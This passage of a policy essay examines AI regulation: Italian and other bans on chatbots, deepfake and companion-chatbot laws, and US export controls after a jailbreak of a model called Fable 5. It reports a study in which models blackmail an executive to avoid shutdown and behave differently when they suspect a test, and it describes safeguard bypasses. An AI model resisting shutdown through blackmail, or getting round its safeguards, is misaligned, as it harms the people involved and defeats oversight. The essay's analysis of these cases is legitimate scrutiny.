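The short bans seem to have achieved far more, but this may be due more to how the companies responded than to how long the bans lasted. OpenAI offered to meet the Garante within days, while DeepSeek denied that European law applied to it. It is hard for a regulator to set a date for lifting a ban when the company refuses to recognize the order.

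DeepSeek did negotiate with another Italian regulator, the competition authority, which also protects consumers. In June 2025 the authority began investigating whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough about "hallucinations", the false statements that chatbots make up. The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026) reports that the company proposed remedies between September and November, including warnings in Italian. DeepSeek had told the Garante it had no plans to enter the Italian market, but within the year it was adapting its product for Italians. Adding a warning is easier than moving data out of China, though, and regulators may resort to open-ended bans when they want something the company won't give.

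The terms of each ban in the table matter more than its duration. Italy published its list of demands in April 2023, so anyone could check whether OpenAI had met them. Malaysia published none, and a company that expects to regain access to a market by making unspecified promises has little reason to commit to expensive changes.

### Did rivals with the same fault get the same treatment?

If a regulator bans one product and ignores others with the same fault, it may have chosen that product because of publicity. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, may have done this when it blocked ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI's competitors had also trained their models on personal data from the web, yet Kreitmeir and Raschky note that Claude and Bard stayed available during the block, as did GitHub Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's technology. But the Garante had already acted in February 2023 against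 Replika, a much less famous companion chatbot, over risks to children.

DeepSeek's treatment varied more by agency than by country. South Korea's privacy commission was applying a rule it already enforced. It had already fined AliExpress, a Chinese shopping site, for passing on customers' details without telling them, and it also acted against the Korean payment company Kakao Pay over a transfer to China, according to IAPP. By April 2026, Italy's competition authority had accepted commitments on hallucination warnings not only from DeepSeek but also from the French company Mistral and a smaller service called Nova AI (AGCM, 2026).

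In the US, the 2026 defense act barred the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea generally, and also named DeepSeek and its parent company, High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. A separate section bans DeepSeek by name from intelligence agencies' systems. Congress may have noticed the problem because DeepSeek was famous, but most of the Pentagon rule is based on the supposed source of the risk, a foreign government's power over the developer.

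"Nudify" apps had been undressing people in photographs for years before Grok did, including schoolgirls in Westfield in 2023. But Grok was part of a large social network, where anyone could request an image in public and spread it at once. This exposed far more people, and a regulator with limited staff should start where most people are at risk. Popular products also attract headlines, however, so a regulator that follows the risk will usually pick the same first target as one that follows the news. The difference shows in the second target. After ChatGPT returned to Italy, the Garante did not order another leading general-purpose chatbot to stop until it acted against DeepSeek almost two years later, following another wave of headlines.

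## Did laws on deepfakes and companion chatbots match the harm?

Governments could bargain over Grok because one company controlled it. Many deepfakes come from free software that anyone can run at home, so lawmakers have mostly targeted the people who publish them and the sites that host them. Companion chatbots, which hold humanlike conversations and can act as a friend or lover, have identifiable makers, and the rules for them apply to the product itself.

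### The Biden robocall

On January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a recorded call in which a voice like President Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone services, described the scheme in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script. An acquaintance cloned Biden's voice with commercial software for $150, and a calling company placed 9,581 calls that evening. The calls displayed a phone number linked to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

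Eighteen days later, the FCC confirmed in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) that a 1991 law restricting calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" also covers AI voices. The ruling was less hasty than its timing suggests. The FCC had opened an inquiry in November 2023 and had written then that voice cloning appeared to fall under the old law. Twenty-six state attorneys general urged it to adopt that reading five days before the robocall, and no commenter objected. In Kingdon's terms, the solution was ready before the event. It also fit the problem, unlike much of the Patriot Act.

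The ruling was also narrower than the news coverage suggested. News outlets ran headlines saying that AI voices in robocalls were now illegal. *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) pointed out the next day that the FCC had only put them under the same rules as other recorded calls, which are legal with restrictions. The ruling did little harm to legitimate callers, but it also gave voters little new protection, because the law already restricted recorded calls, whether a person or a program had produced the voice.

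The punishments came from other laws. The FCC fined Kramer $6 million for faking the caller ID, which a 2009 law prohibits regardless of the call's content. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024). New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer, but a jury acquitted him of every charge, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). AI made little difference to the size of the fine. The FCC had fined the people behind a 2020 robocall campaign to suppress votes $5.1 million, though they used no AI.

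Kramer said he meant the robocall to raise alarms about AI, according to Michigan Public (2024). If that is true, the robocall was a demonstration on voters who hadn't agreed to take part.

California went much further in response to a different fake. In July 2024, Elon Musk shared a parody advertisement with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris. Governor Gavin Newsom promised to outlaw such videos and signed several bills on election deepfakes that September. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down two of the resulting laws, one because it conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts and the other because it violated the right to free speech.

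### The election deepfakes that mostly didn't come

The fear behind these measures was reasonable at the start of 2024, because convincing fakes had become cheap to make and dozens of countries were about to vote. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at Berkeley, described a nightmare scenario to Michigan Public in which a "bombshell" image or recording appeared around election day, too late for anyone to disprove it.

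Researchers who counted AI-generated content after the 2024 elections found far less than people had feared. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Images and Deepfakes Had Little Effect on 2024 Elections* (2024) reports that the Alan Turing Institute found only 27 viral pieces across that summer's British, French and EU elections. It also reports that the News Literacy Project collected nearly 1,000 examples of misinformation about the US presidential election and linked 6% of them, or about 60, to generative AI. People also soon exposed the best-known fakes, the Biden robocall and a set of deepfake videos about Taiwan's outgoing president, as Carr and Köhler recount in *AI-pocalypse Now* (2024).

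In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan found no intent to deceive in half the cases. Campaigns had used AI to translate a candidate's speech, for example. They judged that people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. They argue that the hard part is getting a lie in front of people inclined to believe it, which AI doesn't make cheaper. Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College told Poynter (2024) that accounts with large followings used AI less, and Chang's study found that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes.

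These counts miss fakes that someone sends to a few hundred people in private messages, because researchers can't find those the way they can find viral posts. The argument about distribution has held up better than the other common explanation, that the fakes of 2024 weren't realistic enough. That explanation is no longer reassuring because image and video models have improved so much.

The FCC ruling covered only phone calls, so it can't be why there were so few fake images and videos. The ruling was proportionate because it imposed so little burden that even a small benefit would justify it. California's laws put a much larger burden on political speech, and neither the evidence available in 2024 nor the results since then showed enough harm to justify that.

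### Sexual deepfakes and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

Sexual deepfakes were already harming people. In January 2024, fake sexual images of Taylor Swift spread on X, and one post drew more than 45 million views before the company removed it. Less famous victims had more trouble getting anyone to act. Elliston Berry, a Texas student, was 14 when a classmate made fake nudes of her in 2023, a few weeks before the Westfield case became public. Snapchat left the images up for almost nine months, until Senator Ted Cruz's office intervened. Cruz then co-wrote the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which the House passed by 409 votes to 2 and President Trump signed in May 2025.

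The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, including "digital forgeries", of people without their consent. If the image shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the person is identifiable, that the image isn't a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey.

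The other part applies to websites and apps that mainly carry users' content. Since May 19, 2026, they have had to offer a way to request removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The request must identify the image, state a good-faith belief that the person didn't consent, and include contact details (National Law Review). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, enforces this part. It reminded 15 large companies of their duties and opened a complaints website (FTC, 2026). Each violation can cost a platform $53,088, the agency warned in *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

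The 48-hour rule closely fits what happened to Berry. The platform can remove an image no matter who posted it, so the victim doesn't have to find out who made it, which is often impossible. This corrects the weakness that Richards and colleagues saw in earlier proposals, which relied on punishing perpetrators whom nobody could identify.

Prosecutors have used the criminal part as well:

- In April 2026, James Strahler of Ohio became the first person convicted under the Act. Strahler had used more than 100 AI models to create over 700 illicit images, according to Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026), and later received a 15-year sentence, as 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports.
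- In May, prosecutors in Brooklyn charged two men over deepfakes of celebrities and private women, including recent high school graduates. One had allegedly published at least 240 albums, according to Fortune's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026).
- In June, the government seized two web domains that carried hundreds of thousands of deepfakes, after a tip from Italian police. French police arrested a suspect in Nice.

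Strahler's sentence is weak evidence of the new law's effect, because he also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child abuse, which were already crimes. The Brooklyn case and the seizures are better evidence that the Act filled a gap, since they mainly concern fake images of adults.

The Act's main drawback is the risk to lawful images. It gives the person who posted an image no right to contest its removal and sets no penalty for a false request. If the FTC catches every violation, a platform that leaves an image up faces an expected fine of about $1,060 even when the complaint has only a 2% chance of being valid. Removing the image costs it almost nothing. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online. Free-speech groups had feared this kind of use. It is hard to tell how often false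 requests succeed because the Act doesn't make platforms publish their removal figures. A right of appeal and a penalty for knowingly false requests would have reduced the risk to lawful images without slowing removal for real victims.

It's also unclear which services the Act covers. IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* says the law probably covers messaging and gaming platforms, and may cover a content-sharing feature run by a company whose main business is something else.

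The Act doesn't ban the tools that make the images. In May 2026, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 "nudify" companies, but it could only object that they had no process for removing images from their own platforms. A company could add one and keep selling its software. Minnesota has tried to ban the technology, and Grok's developer, xAI, sued to block the law in July. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, has no sympathy for xAI or nudify apps but argues that Minnesota's ban is so broad that it is unconstitutional. A law that targets toolmakers would prevent some images from being made, which no removal rule can do. But it also has to distinguish nudify apps from ordinary image-editing software, which is much harder than recognizing an intimate picture of someone who says they didn't consent.

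### Did any policy reduce the number of deepfakes?

Abraham and colleagues also tried to answer this question for deepfakes, which have no equivalent of California's collision filings. They used 296 deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the monthly counts for exposure and for public interest, measured by Google searches for "deepfake", then used an algorithm to look for dates when the average level changed.

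The study found that the database gained 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month before March 2022 and 6.5 a month afterwards. The adjusted level stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Abraham and colleagues point out that, unlike a self-driving fleet, this software has no single operator that a regulator can contact.

The increase is clear, but its date and cause are uncertain. The paper connects the March 2022 break with two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but it also calls Roop the tool behind a "2023 viral explosion", and the raw counts stayed near zero through 2022. Changing how quickly old software loses its weight in the exposure measure moved the main break to dates ranging from September 2021 to February 2022.

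That exposure measure is very weak. It counts the "stars" that GitHub users have given to eight deepfake programs, with each star losing half its weight every two years. A star is a bookmark, so someone can star a program without ever opening it, or make thousands of images without starring anything. Stars also don't cover commercial nudify apps or Grok, which need no code. The choice of measure changes the result a lot. From February to September 2025, the database gained 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, the highest rate in the series, but the adjusted risk was close to its long-run average because the star count had grown so much.

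Abraham and colleagues also compared the three months before and after individual policies. Adjusted risk fell by a statistically significant 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok updated its rules in August 2020. It didn't fall after the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety from November 2023, or after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. They conclude that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them, but fail when they can't reach anonymous users.

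That conclusion, which favors the 48-hour rule, is plausible, but these numbers barely support it. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, a three-month window in 2020 would typically contain one incident or none. The same method found an almost equally large increase, 1.77 standard deviations, after Facebook launched a contest to build better deepfake detectors in December 2019. The contest probably didn't cause a surge in deepfakes, so there is little reason to credit TikTok with the fall. The null results for the broad frameworks are no more informative, because the Bletchley Declaration imposed no rules and the AI Act's first prohibitions didn't apply until February 2025. The data also end eight months before platforms had to comply with the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so its effect is still unmeasured.

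The same paper gives an example of how easily a weak count becomes news. The AI Incident Database published an informal blog post calling deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". Four days later, the *Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale.

### Two deaths and two kinds of chatbot

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversation on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. According to her complaint, Setzer had become deeply attached to a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character, which engaged in sexual role-play with him. He had told it about his suicidal thoughts, and in their last exchange it urged him to "come home". In May 2025, a federal judge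 let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several other families' cases in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused Setzer's death.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had started using ChatGPT for homework, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' complaint, filed that August, alleges that over several months ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from letting his family see how he felt. It also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but that nobody intervened. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November reply, arguing that Raine had been suicidal before he used ChatGPT, that he had got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT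 had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. But on the day the family sued, OpenAI had acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

The complaints describe different failures, so a rule aimed at one may do nothing about the other. Setzer's mother blames a product designed for emotional attachment, while Raine's parents blame a general assistant whose safeguards weakened as the conversation went on.

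### What a million conversations a week can't show

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. The figure mostly reflects how many people use ChatGPT and how common suicidal thoughts are, though many readers took it as a measure of the harm ChatGPT does.

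The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 1,400 ChatGPT users would die by suicide each week even if the product had no effect. Some would have confided in it, and their families would find the conversations afterwards. Those conversations would be real and heartbreaking, but nobody could tell from them alone whether the person would have lived without the chatbot.

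The estimate is also sensitive to small detection errors because the behavior is rare. If the true share were 0.05% and the detection software wrongly flagged one user in every thousand, OpenAI would report about 0.15%, three times the real figure. The software may also miss people who never state their intentions plainly. OpenAI warned that such rare conversations are hard to detect and measure.

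Research on actual effects points both ways:

- **Loneliness:** In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, published as *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), talking to a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person.
- **Heavy use:** Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at MIT and OpenAI, followed 981 adults for four weeks and found that those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers didn't control how much each person used it, so lonely people may simply have used it more.
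- **Suicide:** Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika, and 30 volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. The survey had no comparison group, and it couldn't include anyone who had died.
- **Treatment:** Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly gave some of 210 adults a chatbot built for therapy and put the rest on a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by 51% on average among users who had it, far more than on the waiting list. Clinicians had designed this chatbot and staff supervised it, so the result may not carry over to Character.AI.

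A chatbot could plausibly help many people slightly and harm a few severely, and an average would hide the severe harm. The evidence in the Raine complaint is therefore more useful than the 1.2 million figure for choosing a safeguard. If a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager information about methods, that is a fault worth fixing, even if nobody can prove what would have happened otherwise.

### Which rules address the cause?

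The two deaths led to a state law, a federal bill and changes by both companies.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Main requirements or changes |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users of companion chatbots, with extra protection for known minors | A published protocol against suicide and self-harm content, including crisis referrals. For minors, a reminder every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human, and measures against sexually explicit material |
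| GUARD Act, as introduced in the Senate in October 2025 | Chatbot users nationwide | Age verification for everyone, no AI companions for minors, and fines of up to $100,000 for chatbots that solicit sexual conduct from minors or encourage suicide |
| Character.AI's ban, since November 2025 | Its users under 18 | No open-ended chat with characters |
| OpenAI's parental controls, since September 2025 | Teenagers whose accounts are linked to a parent's | Limits on hours and features, and an alert to parents when the system detects acute distress |

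The reminders in SB 243 are probably its least useful part. Character.AI already displayed a notice above Setzer's chats that everything its characters said was made up, and someone can know that a companion is software and still depend on it. The suicide protocol addresses the cause much more directly, and it applies to users of every age. It costs companies little and doesn't require users to show identification. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, so enforcement doesn't depend on a regulator.

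But crisis referrals alone wouldn't be enough. By OpenAI's count, Raine received more than 100 of them, and the conversations continued. Whether the model behaves safely after hours of conversation matters more. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that an updated model gave acceptable answers in 91% of difficult self-harm conversations, up from 77%, on a test the company designed and graded itself. A law could require outside testing of long conversations, which would address the failure in the Raine case more directly than reminders do.

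SB 243's extra protections for children apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out. Another California law should narrow this gap starting in 2027 by requiring phone and computer operating systems to tell apps a user's age bracket.

The GUARD Act would close the gap completely, but with much greater drawbacks. Every adult would have to prove their age before using a chatbot, and companies or their contractors would then hold sensitive records. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a contractor had exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age. Adults who want to discuss an illness or an abusive partner anonymously might also stop using chatbots to do so. The ban on companion chatbots for minors would address the kind of attachment described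 in Setzer's case, but it would also remove whatever comfort other teenagers get from them. Newsom vetoed a similar California bill in 2025 because it might have led to a total ban on minors' use of such products.

Character.AI's own ban had much the same effect on its users without a law. The company said that minors made up less than 10% of its users, so the ban hurt its business less than the announcement suggested. Teenagers can still move to a competitor or lie about their age. The ban looks proportionate for a product built on emotional role-play, with a history of sexual conversations with children. A similar ban on general assistants would be far more disruptive, because teenagers also use them for schoolwork.

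OpenAI's parental controls are less intrusive, and an alert to a parent could have mattered in a case like Raine's, where the family didn't know what he was telling ChatGPT. But a teenager has to agree to link accounts, and those who want to hide their distress are the least likely to do so. They can also unlink the accounts later, although the parent is notified. Stricter safeguards can also turn away people who need help, such as a teenager asking how to support a suicidal friend.

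### Who is still unprotected?

The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets victims of sexual deepfakes get an image removed, but it doesn't let them sue the person who made it or a platform that ignored their request. If the platform hasn't removed the image within 48 hours, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) tells victims to report the platform to the agency, which then decides whether to act. The Act also does little about images that classmates pass around on their phones, as happened in Westfield, because there may be no public post to remove.

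Adults in crisis are the largest group that the chatbot rules neglect. Politicians and companies have focused on children, who are the most sympathetic victims and the easiest to protect without telling adults what they may read. Four of seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 were over suicides, and three of the four people who died were adults, to whom parental controls and age limits wouldn't have applied.

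## How do governments respond to demonstrations of danger?

Governments have usually done little in response to demonstrations of danger. The main exception is the Amazon report on Claude Fable 5, which led the US government to act within about a day. When lawmakers took up deepfakes and companion chatbots, they could meet victims or their families, but a demonstration gives officials only a test result, and they have to guess what would happen outside the test.

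### Two demonstrations that changed little

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, published by Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues in March 2022, describes an experiment at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company. The company used an AI model to propose new medicines and normally steered it away from toxic molecules. For a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons, the researchers steered the model toward toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, including known nerve agents and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

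The researchers didn't make any of these molecules, and predictions of toxicity can be wrong, so the 40,000 figure is not a count of new weapons. Skeptics added that designing a poison is easier than making, storing and using it, and that the known nerve agents are already deadly enough. But these objections don't change the paper's main admission that the researchers had spent years building such software without thinking about how someone might misuse it.

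It is hard to trace any binding rule to the paper. The Chemical Weapons Convention already banned making any toxic chemical for use as a weapon, including undiscovered ones, so a new law would have added less. President Biden's executive order on AI told the Department of Homeland Security to study whether AI could help people make chemical or biological weapons, but it came 19 months after the paper, when ChatGPT had already changed the politics of AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

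The second demonstration, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), gave 16 models from several developers control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

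Critics called the setup contrived. The emails put the compromising secret in plain view, and the scenario left the model few other ways to avoid being shut down, as the researchers acknowledged. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compared research on AI "scheming" with the ape-language studies of the 1970s, which relied too much on striking anecdotes and too little on control conditions. Models also seemed to behave differently when they recognized a test. In a version that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested.

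The 96% figure shows that the developers' training had not ruled out blackmail, which is worth knowing before giving a model access to a real company's email. It is not an estimate of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary office work.

California's SB 53, signed three months later, is the closest thing to a policy response. It requires large developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. But the duty doesn't apply to behavior in a test designed to produce it, so Anthropic wouldn't have had to report the blackmail experiment. The law's connection to the experiment is also weak, because experts advising California's governor had recommended incident reporting before the results came out.

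Neither demonstration gave officials an obvious target to shut down. Many laboratories could use the technique in the drug-discovery experiment, and the blackmail appeared in models from every major developer. Fable 5, by contrast, was a single product from one company, and an official already had a relevant power.

### Mythos and the June 2 order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and said its hacking skills made it too dangerous for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Mythos could find unknown flaws in code that experts had studied for decades, then combine them into working attacks without human help. Under a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to 12 technology and financial companies, and later to about 40 more, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the same flaws.

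The administration approved another 111 organizations, many of them overseas, for the list of users, but Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

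Relations between Anthropic and the Trump administration were also bad because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon labeled the company a "supply chain risk" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

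On June 2, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities and had the NSA's director decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, until industry leaders argued that this would slow American companies relative to China's, according to R Street, a free-market think tank. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs.

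The order's section on frontier models included a disclaimer that nothing in it authorized mandatory licensing. This is weaker than the ban on licensing that R Street describes, because the disclaimer doesn't remove powers that agencies hold under other laws, and a later section expressly preserves those powers. The Commerce Department could therefore use its export powers ten days later without violating the order, although companies that had read the order as a promise had good reason to feel misled.

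### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to vetted partners that day, but Fable 5 had filters that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government about the release several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

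Amazon's researchers soon got Fable 5 to do software security work that its safeguards had at first blocked, and Amazon told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because of the danger AI-assisted hacking posed to banks. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent that other companies' models were a concern. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios.

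Accounts of what happened on June 12 conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and wouldn't describe the threat. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. At 5:21 p.m., a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use either model. By about 10 p.m. both were offline for everyone.

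Both sides may be describing the same conversation, in which Anthropic said it thought the finding was trivial and officials concluded that the company wasn't taking them seriously. The claim that Anthropic declined to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily is fairly well supported, since *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report to the same effect. It is much less clear whether Anthropic refused to fix the flaw, because officials had given it little time and, by its account, few details.

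News coverage of Amazon's finding can't have caused the controls, because few people outside the two companies and the government knew about its report until after the decision. But the public had heard about Anthropic's own warning in April. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that a government will eventually believe you "if you describe your product as a munition in every press release."

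### How the controls ended

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington for talks by June 14, but the talks had stalled by June 16. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods. On June 26 the government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models.

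Sobhan reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls said Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to work with government testers and computing power for government research. Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time.

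Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the federal government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that the administration would approve customers one by one. OpenAI announced the limited preview on June 26 and said the government had requested it. The administration cleared a broad launch 12 days later, on July 8.

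### Was the concern warranted?

The government had some good reasons to worry. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as exceptionally dangerous, Fable 5 ran on the same underlying model, and a company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic had reported a hole in its safeguards. An official who waited for proof might have learned that the hole was serious only after criminals had used it.

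*Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026), an analysis by a government relations strategist, identifies two ways to decide when a model needs controls. The first is to control a model only if it lets an adversary do something that no other available tool allows. The second is to control any model with a dangerous capability, even if competitors offer the same capability. Hoefer thinks critics dismiss the second approach too easily, because a government can't take back a capability once it has spread. The second approach is also easier to administer, since officials don't have to know what every other model can do.

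The argument about irreversibility is stronger for some AI products than for others. Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, so the company could withdraw it at any time. Stolen data and damaged hospitals would be harder to reverse, as would "distillation", in which a competitor trains its own model on millions of another model's answers. These dangers are real, but they depend on what users could get only from Fable 5.

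On that point the evidence mostly favors Anthropic. The company says less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers used software with flaws that were already public or that they had planted, and that Fable 5 did everyday defensive work. Anthropic chose to show her the report, but she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and was risking a reputation built over a long career in the field.

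Sacks, by contrast, said the bypass made a "cyber weapon" operable. These descriptions may differ less than they seem to. Security teams often confirm that a repair works by writing code that triggers the flaw, and an attacker could use similar code to break in. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, explained in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that such a "proof of concept" helps both defenders and attackers. He added that only the Mythos models could turn one into a fully autonomous attack, and that Amazon wasn't claiming to have unlocked that ability in Fable 5.

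Anthropic has since proposed four criteria for rating jailbreaks, which help to show where the disagreement lies.

| Criterion | What makes a jailbreak more serious | Amazon's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | It goes far beyond what other tools can do | Low, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right |
| Breadth | It works for many kinds of attack | Disputed: Anthropic calls it narrow, but routine security work can involve almost any software |
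| Ease of weaponization | It takes little skill or effort | Moderate to low, since Moussouris describes several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Other people can easily find it | Probably high, because it needed no exotic method |

A high discoverability score matters little if the capability gain is close to zero. However, Anthropic wrote the criteria after the dispute, and a company that wanted its own case to look minor would naturally put capability gain first. Capability gain is still the right place to start, because stopping people from using one model does little good if another gives them the same help.

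Officials could also have treated the finding as a sign of worse to come. If Amazon found a narrow bypass within days, someone else might soon find a broader one. This is reasonable, but it requires knowing how surprising the narrow bypass was. Suppose an official initially thought Fable 5's safeguards were equally likely to be strong or weak. If testers would quickly find a narrow bypass in 90% of models with strong safeguards and 99% of models with weak ones, finding one raises the chance that Fable 5's are weak only from 50% to 52%. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities, would be much stronger evidence. If testers would find one in 1% of models with strong safeguards and 30% of models with weak ones, finding one would raise the chance from 50% to 97%.

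Anthropic had predicted narrow bypasses when it launched Fable 5. It said that government and private testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal bypass. Amazon's report was therefore close to what one should expect from a well-protected model.

The government may also have had secret intelligence. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) mentions reported concerns about unauthorized Chinese access. Hoefer cautions that the claim that a China-linked group used Mythos came from a single source, and that Anthropic said the government had never raised it. If true, the claim would have been a good reason to tighten access to Mythos, but it would not have made Amazon's finding about Fable 5 any more serious.

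Concern about models as capable as Mythos was therefore warranted, and so was an urgent look at Amazon's report. Judging by the public evidence, though, the report added little to what the government already knew.

### Did export controls fit the danger?

Export law let the Commerce Department act immediately through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under its "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers this legal framework plausible, at least on its face.

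It is hard to say what Anthropic had exported. Fable 5's customers receive answers to their questions but not the model's weights. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers could count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. That might justify controls on dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would require showing that Anthropic's filters couldn't block those answers. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because they hadn't traditionally covered it.

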